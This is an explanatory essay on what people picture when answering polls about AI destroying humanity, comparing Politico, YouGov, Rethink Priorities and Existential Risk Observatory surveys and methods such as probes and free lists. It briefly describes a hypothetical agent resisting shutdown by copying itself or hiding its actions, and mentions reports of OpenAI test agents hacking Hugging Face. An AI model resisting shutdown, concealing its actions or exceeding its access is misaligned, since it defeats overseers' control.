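# What people have in mind when they answer survey questions about AI catastrophe

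## The poll questions and the different things an answer can mean

Pollsters now regularly ask the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or escape human control, and large shares of respondents say it could. Public First, a London polling firm, asked 2,064 US adults a question of this kind in an online survey for the American news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026), an Urdu report on the same poll, gives the rest of the answers.

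| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Very little | 15% |
| None | 7% |
| Unsure | 15% |

The top three rows add up to 63%, the headline number that news stories carry. The margin of error is 2.2 points, so sampling error is a much smaller problem than uncertainty about what those respondents had in mind. Someone who says that AI might destroy humanity can be thinking of killer robots from a film, mass unemployment, terrorists using a chatbot, or an AI system that turns on its makers, and all of these answers count equally toward the total.

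News outlets retold the number in stronger terms than the respondents had used. The respondents had estimated a risk, but Common Dreams described them as afraid in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can think a danger is real without being preoccupied with it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% called human extinction because of AI likely and only 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That is a demanding test of concern, since a person can dread something and still vote on the price of groceries, but it does show that calling people "terrified"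 requires evidence beyond their estimate of the risk.

The 63% figure also depends on counting the 26% who chose "moderate", the middle option on a five-step scale. Without them, it falls to 37%. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews how features of question design, including the offer of a middle option, affect answers.

Other pollsters have worded their questions differently and got different results. Most of their questions are either extinction items, which ask whether AI could end, destroy or threaten the survival of humanity, or loss-of-control items, which ask whether humans will lose control of AI. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in late October 2025 included both. Android Central reported that 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity", while 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too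 advanced for humans to control. So at least a tenth of the sample expected humans to lose control of AI without expecting the end of humanity. Some pollsters ask about concern instead of likelihood. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, part of a series that began in 2023, also reports concern.

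The 53% is about twice the 27% that Jain reported some seven months later, though both figures count people who thought the outcome likely. The polls differed in date and sample, and the gap may have more than one cause. One may be the verb. A person who agrees that AI will "destroy humanity", in the sense of ruining human life, may well be unwilling to say that humans will go extinct.

### Four pictures behind one answer

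A survey item such as "AI will destroy humanity" doesn't include a mechanism, so respondents have to supply their own. The four invented respondents below all choose "moderate risk".

A retired postman thinks of the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer becomes self-aware, decides that people are its enemy and sends robots to kill them. He has seen clips of real robots doing backflips, and he supposes that somebody will put a gun on one.

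A bookkeeper thinks of her own job and then of her children's jobs. She takes "destroy humanity" to mean that people survive but have no useful work, stop thinking for themselves and lose the habit of dealing with one another.

A nurse imagines a small group of extremists who get a chatbot to help them make a virus, or a government that lets software choose its bombing targets. This is misuse, which means harm done by people who use AI as a tool. In both cases, the AI does exactly what its users want.

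A programmer has in mind a misaligned agent, which is an AI system that acts on its own towards aims its makers did not intend. Suppose a company builds a system to pursue a goal over months with little supervision. The system will miss the goal if someone switches it off, so people become an obstacle, and a sufficiently capable system has a reason to prevent the shutdown, for example by copying itself elsewhere or hiding what it is doing. In the programmer's picture, the system doesn't need a body, hatred or consciousness to do this.

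The bookkeeper, at least, has real counterparts. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could "just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. Theusch was talking about AI in general, not about extinction. In the poll covered by the article, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce. Someone who pictures driverless trucks could sincerely agree with both.

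These pictures overlap. The postman's robots, like the programmer's system, act against their makers' wishes, and if he described them briefly enough ("it gets too smart and turns on us"), his answer would be indistinguishable from the programmer's. But they would be reassured by different things. A ban on armed robots might satisfy the postman but not the programmer, whose dangerous system could be a program in a data centre. The nurse would want limits on who can use powerful models. The bookkeeper would want her job protected, and a perfectly obedient AI would worry her as much as a disobedient one, possibly more.

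Questions about policy may not distinguish the four invented respondents either, because all four could support a pause in AI development. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the benefits.

A poll has mixed interpretations when respondents give the same answer but understand the question differently. A separate problem is that some respondents have no opinion and pick "moderate" to be obliging or to reach the next screen. An "unsure" option, which 15% chose in the Politico poll, catches some of these people but doesn't reduce mixed interpretations.

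### How a person arrives at an answer

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps, following an account that the psychologist Roger Tourangeau put into its standard form in the 1980s. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, forms a judgement from it, and fits that judgement to one of the available options. People hurry through these steps or skip some of them, particularly online. The division is still useful because the four pictures do not all affect the answer at the same step.

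The bookkeeper differs from the others at the stage of understanding. She has taken "destroy" figuratively, as people do when they say that television destroyed conversation. The nurse has also chosen an interpretation, reasonably taking the question to include people using AI to destroy humanity. If a pollster asked whether nuclear weapons could destroy humanity, everyone would assume that people would launch them. In ordinary English, "X could destroy humanity" covers the case where people use X to do it, and nothing in a short extinction item rules that reading out.

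Films influence what people recall when they answer. The postman may understand the question exactly as the programmer does, as one about machines that kill everybody, but the most vivid thing he remembers is a scene from a film. What people recall also depends on recent news. Landymore noted that shortly before the Politico poll, a researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. The programmer had recent news to recall too. The Express Tribune's story on the poll linked to another about OpenAI's "rogue agents", which had probed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before a major hack.

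From news of this kind, someone may also remember only that the people who build AI say it could kill everyone, believe them, and answer on that basis, perhaps without picturing any particular way it could happen. About half of the Politico respondents thought that AI leaders who give such warnings mean them, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

The respondents weigh different things when they judge the risk. The nurse considers how many malicious people there are and how much help they could get. The programmer follows an argument about what a capable system would do, and the postman has to decide how much to discount a film because it is fiction. The bookkeeper may be nearly certain that the losses she has in mind will happen, but feel that they fall short of destruction, and so answer "moderate". She uses "moderate risk" to mean a strong chance of a partial disaster, while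 the programmer uses it to mean a modest chance of a total one.

The response options then hide any remaining differences in what respondents mean. "Moderate" has no number attached, so one respondent may use it for a chance of one in twenty and another for one in three, and both answers get the same code in the data file.

### Ways of finding out what people meant

The simplest way to learn what people have in mind is to ask an open-ended question, which they answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In one version, the free list, respondents name several things of one kind, such as possible causes of human extinction. To count the answers, researchers first sort them into categories, which is called coding.

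Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* contains a coded set of such answers, about AI in general. Threats to jobs came up in 5% of voters' answers, the potential for abuse in 3% and fears out of science fiction in 1%. The voters were reacting to AI as a whole, and a short answer tends to include only the first thing that came to mind, so the 1% should not be read as the share of voters who have film robots in mind when answering an extinction item. Another 10% were afraid or called AI dangerous. The category doesn't record what they were afraid of, so any of the four invented respondents could be in it. Open-ended answers are good evidence of what is uppermost in people's minds but weak evidence that someone does not hold a view, and they often leave out the mechanism.

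A probe gets closer to what respondents have in mind, because it asks them what they meant by a particular answer. Probing everyone on every question would make a survey too long, so in 1966 the sociologist Howard Schuman proposed the random probe. As the General Social Survey's *Methodological Report 51* describes it, interviewers ask random subsamples of respondents to explain or elaborate on, in their own words, their answers to a sample of the closed questions. The market-research magazine Quirk's describes a similar technique, "frame-of-reference probing", in which researchers ask all or some of the sample how they interpreted a question.

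Because the probe goes to randomly chosen respondents, their explanations can represent those of the whole sample. The Politico poll could have used this method cheaply. About 1,300 of its respondents saw at least a moderate risk. If Public First had asked a random 200 of them what they were thinking of, and 30% had described misuse, the true share among the 1,300 would probably have been within about six percentage points of that, which is precise enough to tell a common picture from a rare one.

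The answers would still depend heavily on how the probe is worded. Asked "Why do you say that?", a respondent can justify their answer with "because it's moving too fast" without describing what they imagined, if anything. "How do you imagine that happening?" would bring out more, but it also pushes people who had imagined nothing to make something up.

In a cognitive interview, a researcher has someone answer a draft question and then asks how they understood it and reached their answer. These interviews are useful because misreadings mostly go unnoticed. *Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* points out that respondents can misunderstand the intent of a closed question without giving any sign of it, and may not realize it themselves. The bookkeeper would never have questioned the word "destroy", because its meaning was clear to her. Cognitive interviews can reveal such readings, including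 ones that nobody on the research team had thought of. But researchers usually conduct a few dozen at most and pick participants for variety rather than at random, so the interviews can show that a reading exists without showing how common it is.

Probes and cognitive interviews both ask people to explain an answer after they have given it, and the reason they give may not match what they pictured while answering. A respondent who pictured the *Terminator* might feel foolish about it and mention something they once heard about hackers instead. They may also have forgotten the image or never noticed it, so an inaccurate explanation isn't necessarily a lie. If people do change their reasons in this way, the counts will be too low for images that sound childish and too high for respectable ones. The size of the error is hard to know because only the respondent can report what they pictured.

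A split sample can show how people interpret a question without asking them to describe their own thinking. Researchers randomly divide the respondents into groups, give each group a different version of the question and compare the answers. One half might get "AI could destroy humanity" and the other "an AI system acting on its own, against its makers' wishes, could kill every human being". If 63% saw at least a moderate risk in the first version and 40% in the second, the 23-point difference would suggest that many of the 63% were thinking of something other than a misaligned agent.

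An unchanged total would be harder to interpret. The specific wording might lose the bookkeeper but gain someone who had found the vague version too silly to take seriously, leaving the total the same. Or the bookkeeper might still choose "moderate" because she dislikes AI and the question lets her say so. Two separate polls in 2023 provide a weaker comparison of this type. YouGov reworded its extinction question so that it no longer assumed AI could end humanity, and the share of people who were concerned hardly changed. The original wording evidently hadn't created the concern, but the similar percentages don't show what respondents in either poll were picturing.

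## YouGov's question on AI ending the human race

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about extinction since April 2023, so the answers can be compared over more than three years: "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI will cause ..." Respondents choose between very concerned, somewhat concerned, not very concerned, not at all concerned and not sure. YouGov usually adds the first two together.

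YouGov's first poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), covered 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023. Of these, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 23% not very and 17% not at all, with 13% unsure. Later polls were far smaller (1,112 people in June 2025, for example), so their figures can easily be off by three or four points.

| Date of poll | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
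|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 (revised poll) | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 43% |
| March 2024 | 15% | 39% |
| December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | 14% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% | 45% |

Concern fell in YouGov's November 2023 poll and again in YouGov (2024). It was lowest in December 2024 and had changed little by March 2025. It then rose in YouGov (2025) and again in YouGov (2026), almost to its April 2023 level. That first poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development, which may have raised its figure. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just larger than chance could produce in polls of this size, but the 2026 result makes a real rise more plausible.

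The totals for April 2023 and spring 2026 are nearly the same, but the gap between young and old disappeared. In the revised poll of April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43% and 44%. Each age group contained at most a few hundred people, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large change.

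Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, YouGov reported, the figures were 61% and 44%. The spring 2026 poll, which divided people by party instead of ideology, found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned, too close to call a difference. Party and ideology don't match exactly, so these polls don't establish that liberals changed their minds over the summer. But the parties also differed that September on how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans answered "very serious". The rise among liberals could mean that more of them fear the same thing, or that they now have something else in mind when they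 read the question about AI ending humanity.

### The revised poll of April 2023

The first poll had three questions, and the one about extinction came last. Respondents had already said how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in AI development. The pause question quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", so respondents saw that warning just before the extinction question.

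After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll within days, this time of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and changed the order of the rest:

1. Respondents said how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned they were about that, whatever the cause.
2. They rated how likely AI was to bring it about, alongside eight other possible causes. YouGov had drawn the list partly from answers to an earlier open-ended question.
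3. Only those who had not called extinction by AI "impossible" went on to say how concerned they were about it.
4. The pause question came after the questions on AI and extinction.

The filter removed 10% of the sample. Of all respondents, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, both within a percentage point of the first poll. About half of those who saw the concern question were very or somewhat concerned.

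This is good evidence that the earlier questions did not produce the 46%. It isn't conclusive, because YouGov made all the changes at once and compared two separate polls. Removing the open letter may have lowered concern while asking about the end of humanity first raised it by a similar amount.

In the second poll, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the pause question. Support for a pause was 57% with no background, 61% with the open letter and 60% with the letter and its critics. If the letter added only about four points to support for the pause it called for, it probably hadn't added much to the answers on extinction.

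Respondents may picture different things even when the totals are similar, and earlier questions in a poll might change what they picture without changing the total. Before the extinction item in the spring 2026 poll, respondents rated their concern about harms such as deepfakes, job losses and harmful weapons, and estimated the chance that AI would become conscious. The last published question before it asked whether they trusted military leaders or military AI systems more with decisions about deadly force, though YouGov left 55 questions out of the published results, so others may have come in between. Someone who has just answered those questions is surely more likely to think of armed machines than someone who has just rated asteroids and pandemics. Yet the total was 45%, compared with 46% in the revised poll.

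Some evidence suggests that respondents interpret a vague question narrowly. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. In the revised 2023 poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so anyone who counted them should have been at least as concerned about "a technology" as about nuclear weapons alone. Opinion may have changed in the three years between the polls, but it is more likely that many people took "technology" to mean computers, phones and perhaps AI, especially as the 2026 survey also asked about privacy and misinformation.

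The revised poll had already found something similar. Before it named any cause, 43% were concerned about the human race ending, fewer than were concerned about each of nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. YouGov called this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. But the fallacy is about probability, and it isn't necessarily a mistake to be more concerned about a war one can imagine than about an abstract ending. In both cases, naming a cause seems to give people something to be concerned about.

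### What "concerned" measures

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) objected to the wording of YouGov's question in a report on its own poll, published on the Effective Altruism Forum. It pointed out that people might answer according to how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt about it, or some mixture of these.

YouGov can count two people on opposite sides even when they agree about the risk. If both put the chance of AI ending the human race at 1%, one might answer "very concerned" because nothing worse could ever happen, while the other might answer "not very concerned" because they don't think a 1% chance is worth worrying about.

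The question is ambiguous, but YouGov's figures suggest that few people answer purely by how bad the event would be. The spring 2026 poll also asked about 15 other possible results of AI, showing each respondent ten of them at random. The share who were very concerned about these ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for deepfakes. For the end of the human race it was 18%, the lowest of all, which would be very unlikely if people had been rating only how bad each outcome would be.

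People can think something is likely to end humanity without being concerned about it. In the revised poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to do so. But 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some people expect a last judgement and don't dread it. The close match between the two figures for AI may be partly a coincidence.

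Rethink Priorities tried to separate these meanings in an April 2023 survey of 2,444 US adults. It recruited them through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and adjusted the results to represent the population. One question asked how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Extinction is just one of those effects, so even fewer people must worry a lot about it. These results make it unlikely that nearly half the country is living in fear, and they suggest that many of YouGov's "very concerned" respondents were expressing a judgement more than describing how they felt day to day.

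Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's 44% came from a question with no time limit, so its respondents could have been thinking centuries ahead. "Somewhat likely" may also be easier to choose than "moderately likely".

Rethink Priorities considered whether people were hiding their views for fear of sounding unhinged or naive, so it asked them to guess what share of the public thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who had called it that likely themselves. Some respondents may have held back, but people may also just be bad at guessing what others believe, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

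Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly correlated with daily worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggested that job loss and damage to society are easier to imagine than extinction, but added that a general question about good and harm might capture every kind of concern.

The other result comes from a comparison with a Monmouth University poll from earlier in 2023, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good than harm from AI, against 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Rethink Priorities thought Monmouth's description might have led people to imagine hostile machines. But its own poll also offered more answer options than Monmouth's, and the difference is too large to attribute confidently to one phrase.

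### Rating AI and choosing it from a list

Far fewer respondents pick AI when they have to choose it over other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three things most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, and "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, behind climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Including robots in the label may have attracted some respondents and deterred others. Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice in its poll. An estimated 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which came last among the five specific threats.

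In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 1,770 adults rated statements about AI's future. Majorities thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity and that it would advance beyond human control.

| Poll | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Rated their concern about AI ending the human race | 46% concerned |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Rated its likelihood, with no time limit | 44% at least somewhat likely |
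| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Rated the likelihood of extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Chose the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Chose up to three likeliest causes | 16% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Rated "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Rated AI advancing beyond human control | 63% at least somewhat likely |

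One person could contribute to both the high figures and the low ones without contradicting herself. Imagine a woman who gives nuclear war a 20% chance of ending humanity some day, climate change 15%, a pandemic 12% and AI 10%. She might well call a 10% chance of extinction "somewhat likely" and say she is somewhat concerned. Asked for the single most likely cause, she says nuclear war, and asked for the top three, she leaves out AI because it ranks fourth. She thinks humanity won't end in the next ten years. She also thinks AI is quite likely to escape human control, since that could happen without anybody dying.

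Rating questions let people express concern about everything at once, and some do. In the revised 2023 poll, one in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and 25% were concerned about an alien invasion. Only 2% picked aliens from the 2025 list. AI fell from 46% in the 2023 ratings to 16% on the 2025 list, while nuclear weapons fell only from 66% to 55% (the list said "nuclear war"). Many people seem to accept AI as a danger when a pollster mentions it, but comparatively few put it near the top.

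Competition between the options doesn't explain the whole fall. The percentages in the August 2025 poll imply that respondents who chose anything picked an average of about 2.3 options, out of a possible three. Many could therefore have added AI without dropping another option, but didn't. Some of them may be concerned about AI but not consider it one of the "most likely" causes, which is a stricter test.

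The question format can reverse a political difference. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI from YouGov's list, by 18% to 12%, and Rethink Priorities found a similar gap, 6% to 3%. On the concern item in spring 2026, Democrats were, if anything, slightly more concerned. The lists probably understate how seriously Democrats take AI, because so many of them use one of their choices on climate change (56% in August 2025, compared with 12% of Republicans).

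Although the figures can fit together, individual respondents may not have had consistent views. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) lists the other statements in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, including that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", which 61% thought likely. Since 63% also thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, at least 24% must have thought both were likely. These answers don't quite contradict each other, because people lose control of plenty of things less intelligent than themselves, and "somewhat likely" can mean no more than "it might happen". Still, many respondents seem to have considered each statement separately and agreed if it sounded plausible.

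In his article, Jerry Hildenbrand wrote that he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He explained that he expected scammers, thieves and people with an agenda to use AI to deceive everyone else, until society became "a dystopian nightmare". He largely dismissed *Terminator*-style killer robots and blamed the whole thing on "us".

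## What people name when asked what could end humanity

YouGov's question named AI, so respondents didn't have to think of it themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more public attention to the risk of extinction from AI, doesn't mention AI in its question. Since December 2022 it has asked people to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It recruits about 300 US adults each time through Prolific, the same pool of survey-takers that Rethink Priorities used. It counts respondents as aware of the risk if they list AI or something like it, including "robots" and "computers" but not "technology".

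| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | 95% margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±5 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6 |
| Summer 2026 (by mid-August) | 34% | +10 | ±7 |

The margins of error come from the standard formula for the difference between two shares, with 300 people in each survey. For the latest rise, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 7 points, so the real rise was probably between 3 and 17 points. Chance could easily explain the small rise between April 2023 and April 2024, but not the rise from 7% to 34%.

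The Observatory suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years. The share rose 10 points in about eight months, compared with 9 points in the previous 20 months. But if the recent rise was really only 3 or 4 points, near the bottom of its uncertainty range, the pace hardly changed.

The formula also assumes a random sample, but Prolific's members sign themselves up. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, reported the first survey. In a comment, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's unadjusted samples are quite liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Prolific's members may also use AI more than most people do. In YouGov's revised poll of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending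 humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Such a skew would affect the level more than the trend, provided the pool hasn't changed much since 2022.

The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. It calls the method rough and says that some participants contradict themselves or don't take every question seriously. It also has a stake in the result. Barten has written that low awareness is a major reason AI regulation fails, and that the group does media work to raise awareness. Still, the coding rule is simple and leaves little room for biased counting.

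### How news gets AI onto the list

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer", with heavy media coverage, may have caused the latest rise. The incidents that summer included an OpenAI agent under test hacking Hugging Face, which X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) covered. The Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* similarly pointed to coverage of ChatGPT to explain the rise between the first two surveys.

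News can change lists like these. YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries* describes two polls in which Britons picked likely causes of extinction, one before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and one after. The share picking nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while the shares picking other causes hardly changed.

The Observatory's first survey tested the effect of news on 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten groups of 50. They filled in the free list, read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI, and then filled in the list again. On average, 40% added AI or moved it higher. They had just been shown the subject and could probably guess what the researchers were interested in, so the result is weak evidence about lasting beliefs, but it suggests that one article or video can be enough to get AI onto someone's list. A summer of stories about runaway agents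 could have had the same effect on many people who already found the danger plausible but hadn't thought of it when asked.

### The British list

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a survey that put almost the same question to a larger sample. Elsey and Moss, who work at Rethink Priorities, surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain through Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024. Each respondent listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Elsey and Moss weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote, which should remove part of the skew that Wildeford described.

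| Cause named | Estimated share of British adults |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Cosmic events, such as asteroids | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

War in general had its own category. It must also have ranked well ahead of AI, because 75% named either war or weapons of mass destruction, so AI ranked seventh at best.

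Respondents typed more than 4,000 short answers in their own words. Elsey and Moss defined 18 causes, plus categories for other answers and for nonsense, and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers. The model assigned each distinct answer to a category and rated how well it fitted. In a second pass, it checked each assignment against the category's definition. A human coder then confirmed or corrected the results. Elsey and Moss kept this manual check because they hadn't formally measured the model's accuracy, though they thought its sorting was very good. The risk of error is small for answers about AI, since words like "AI" or "robots" make them easy to recognise.

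About 90% of the respondents named exactly three causes, so naming one left room for only two others. This may explain why voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI more than other parties' voters did, although the party's manifesto did not mention AI risk. Elsey and Moss suggest that Reform voters had room for a less obvious cause because they seldom named climate change. They advise caution about the pattern, but it resembles the American one, in which Republicans picked AI more often than Democrats did.

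### Naming a risk and believing in it

In April 2023, 12% of the Observatory's respondents named AI, while 46% of YouGov's were concerned about it ending humanity, a gap far too large to be explained by sampling. The first survey showed a similar gap among the same people. Only 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI, yet when the Observatory asked all of them directly for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, the average answer was 13.5%. A few very high answers can raise an average, but some of that 13.5% must have come from people who had just left AI off their lists.

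As with YouGov's list, some respondents who take AI seriously will leave it out because they rank three other causes higher. Commenters on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* raised this objection, and the reply was that the effect is probably small because hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction. Even if that is true, the question asks for three events whether or not the respondent worries about them, and the British respondents had no trouble naming three.

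Elsey and Moss offer two further explanations, both speculative, for why 9% of their respondents named AI while 17% of Britons chose it in YouGov (2023), where respondents picked up to three causes from a list. People may not think of AI on their own but find the danger plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, which is less of a problem when the pollster has already offered AI as an answer. AI gained from being on YouGov's list even though climate change fell from 58% on the free list to 38% on YouGov's, as one would expect if YouGov's respondents picked fewer causes each.

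In the United States, though, 16% picked AI from YouGov's list in August 2025, while 24% named it unprompted in the Observatory's survey that December. The Observatory's figure may be higher because its sample was unusual, or YouGov's may be lower because respondents didn't use all their choices. Either explanation is more likely than people choosing AI less often because it was on a list.

Direct questions may partly create the beliefs they measure. The Observatory found that when it asked for a probability, many respondents would "just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see any risk of extinction from AI. The free list is a better guide to what these people think, since they had no view until someone asked for one, but the direct question is better for respondents who have long believed that AI is dangerous and rank it fourth. We can't tell from the percentages alone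 how many respondents there are of each kind.

Naming AI doesn't imply thinking extinction is likely, either. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans on Prolific for the chance that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years from any cause. The median answer was 5% in both surveys that asked this, in 2022 and 2024, and about a quarter of respondents put the chance below 1%. Someone in that quarter can still name possible causes in answer to an open-ended question. Some of the Observatory's 34% may likewise have considered AI one of the three most likely causes of extinction while thinking extinction itself unlikely. This may be why the figure is higher than the 27% of registered voters who called extinction from AI likely in the poll that Jain described for The Argument, taken only a few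 months earlier.

"Aware" is therefore an awkward name for what the Observatory counts. In a discussion of *Paper Summary* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that most people already know the idea of robots taking over the world, whether they dismiss it as science fiction or hope to be dead by then. Barten answered that more than 90% of respondents had named neither AI nor robots, and concluded that people must think a robot takeover very unlikely or more than a century away. Both could be right, since a person can have seen *The Matrix* and still not think of it when listing what might really kill everybody.

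### What a one-word answer leaves out

The bookkeeper, who took "destroy" figuratively, is the least likely of the four invented respondents to list AI as a cause of extinction. Most of the people Coleman and colleagues asked about their assumptions had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone alive. The postman would write "robots" and the programmer would write "AI". The Observatory would count these as the same answer, as would Elsey and Moss.

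The nurse might not be counted as naming AI. If she expects extremists to make a virus with a chatbot's help, she would naturally write "bioterrorism" or "a man-made virus". Elsey and Moss had a separate category for man-made pandemics, and a careful coder would rightly put her answer there. Similarly, someone who expects a military AI system to mistake a flock of birds for a missile attack may write only "nuclear war". People listing causes could name either the weapon or whoever sets it off, and they will usually name the weapon. So free lists probably miss AI misuse more often than they miss AI systems acting on their own. Some of the people who don't name AI but express concern once a pollster mentions it may, like the nurse, have already had AI in mind when they named something else.

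Some British respondents may have meant more than they wrote in their short answers. Those who named nuclear weapons tended not to name war, and vice versa. Elsey and Moss think that people who wrote "war" may have felt that this already covered nuclear war. If so, the 42% figure for nuclear weapons understates how many people had them in mind, and sorting the answers better could not correct it, because those respondents never wrote that detail down.

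The rules for counting answers as AI cause smaller errors in both directions. The Observatory counts "computers" as AI even if the respondent meant a failure of the banking system. Neither group counts "technology", although YouGov's experience with the word suggests that some people who use it mean AI.

Longer answers from experts are not always clearer. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The team tried automated methods but eventually coded 3,718 answers by hand. They classed 3.4% as existential risk and another 4.0% as "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will share human values and stay under human control. The share with something like the programmer's worry could therefore be more than twice as high as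 3.4%, depending on which answers a coder counts.

Malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%) were the two largest categories. The team defined malicious use as deliberate harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but Karanam notes that few respondents said who would do what. The published example of misuse is an answer calling AI "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". "The wrong hands" sounds much more like criminals than people using a program incorrectly, and another coder might well have classified the answer as malicious use.

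## Why some people rejected a warning about extinction from AI

Respondents who just write "AI" on a list of causes don't explain how AI would bring about the end, but those who add a sentence or two sometimes do. The most useful collection of such explanations is from 2023, written by Americans who had just rejected a well-known warning about extinction from AI.

### The warning as a survey question

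The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the warning, a single sentence titled *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

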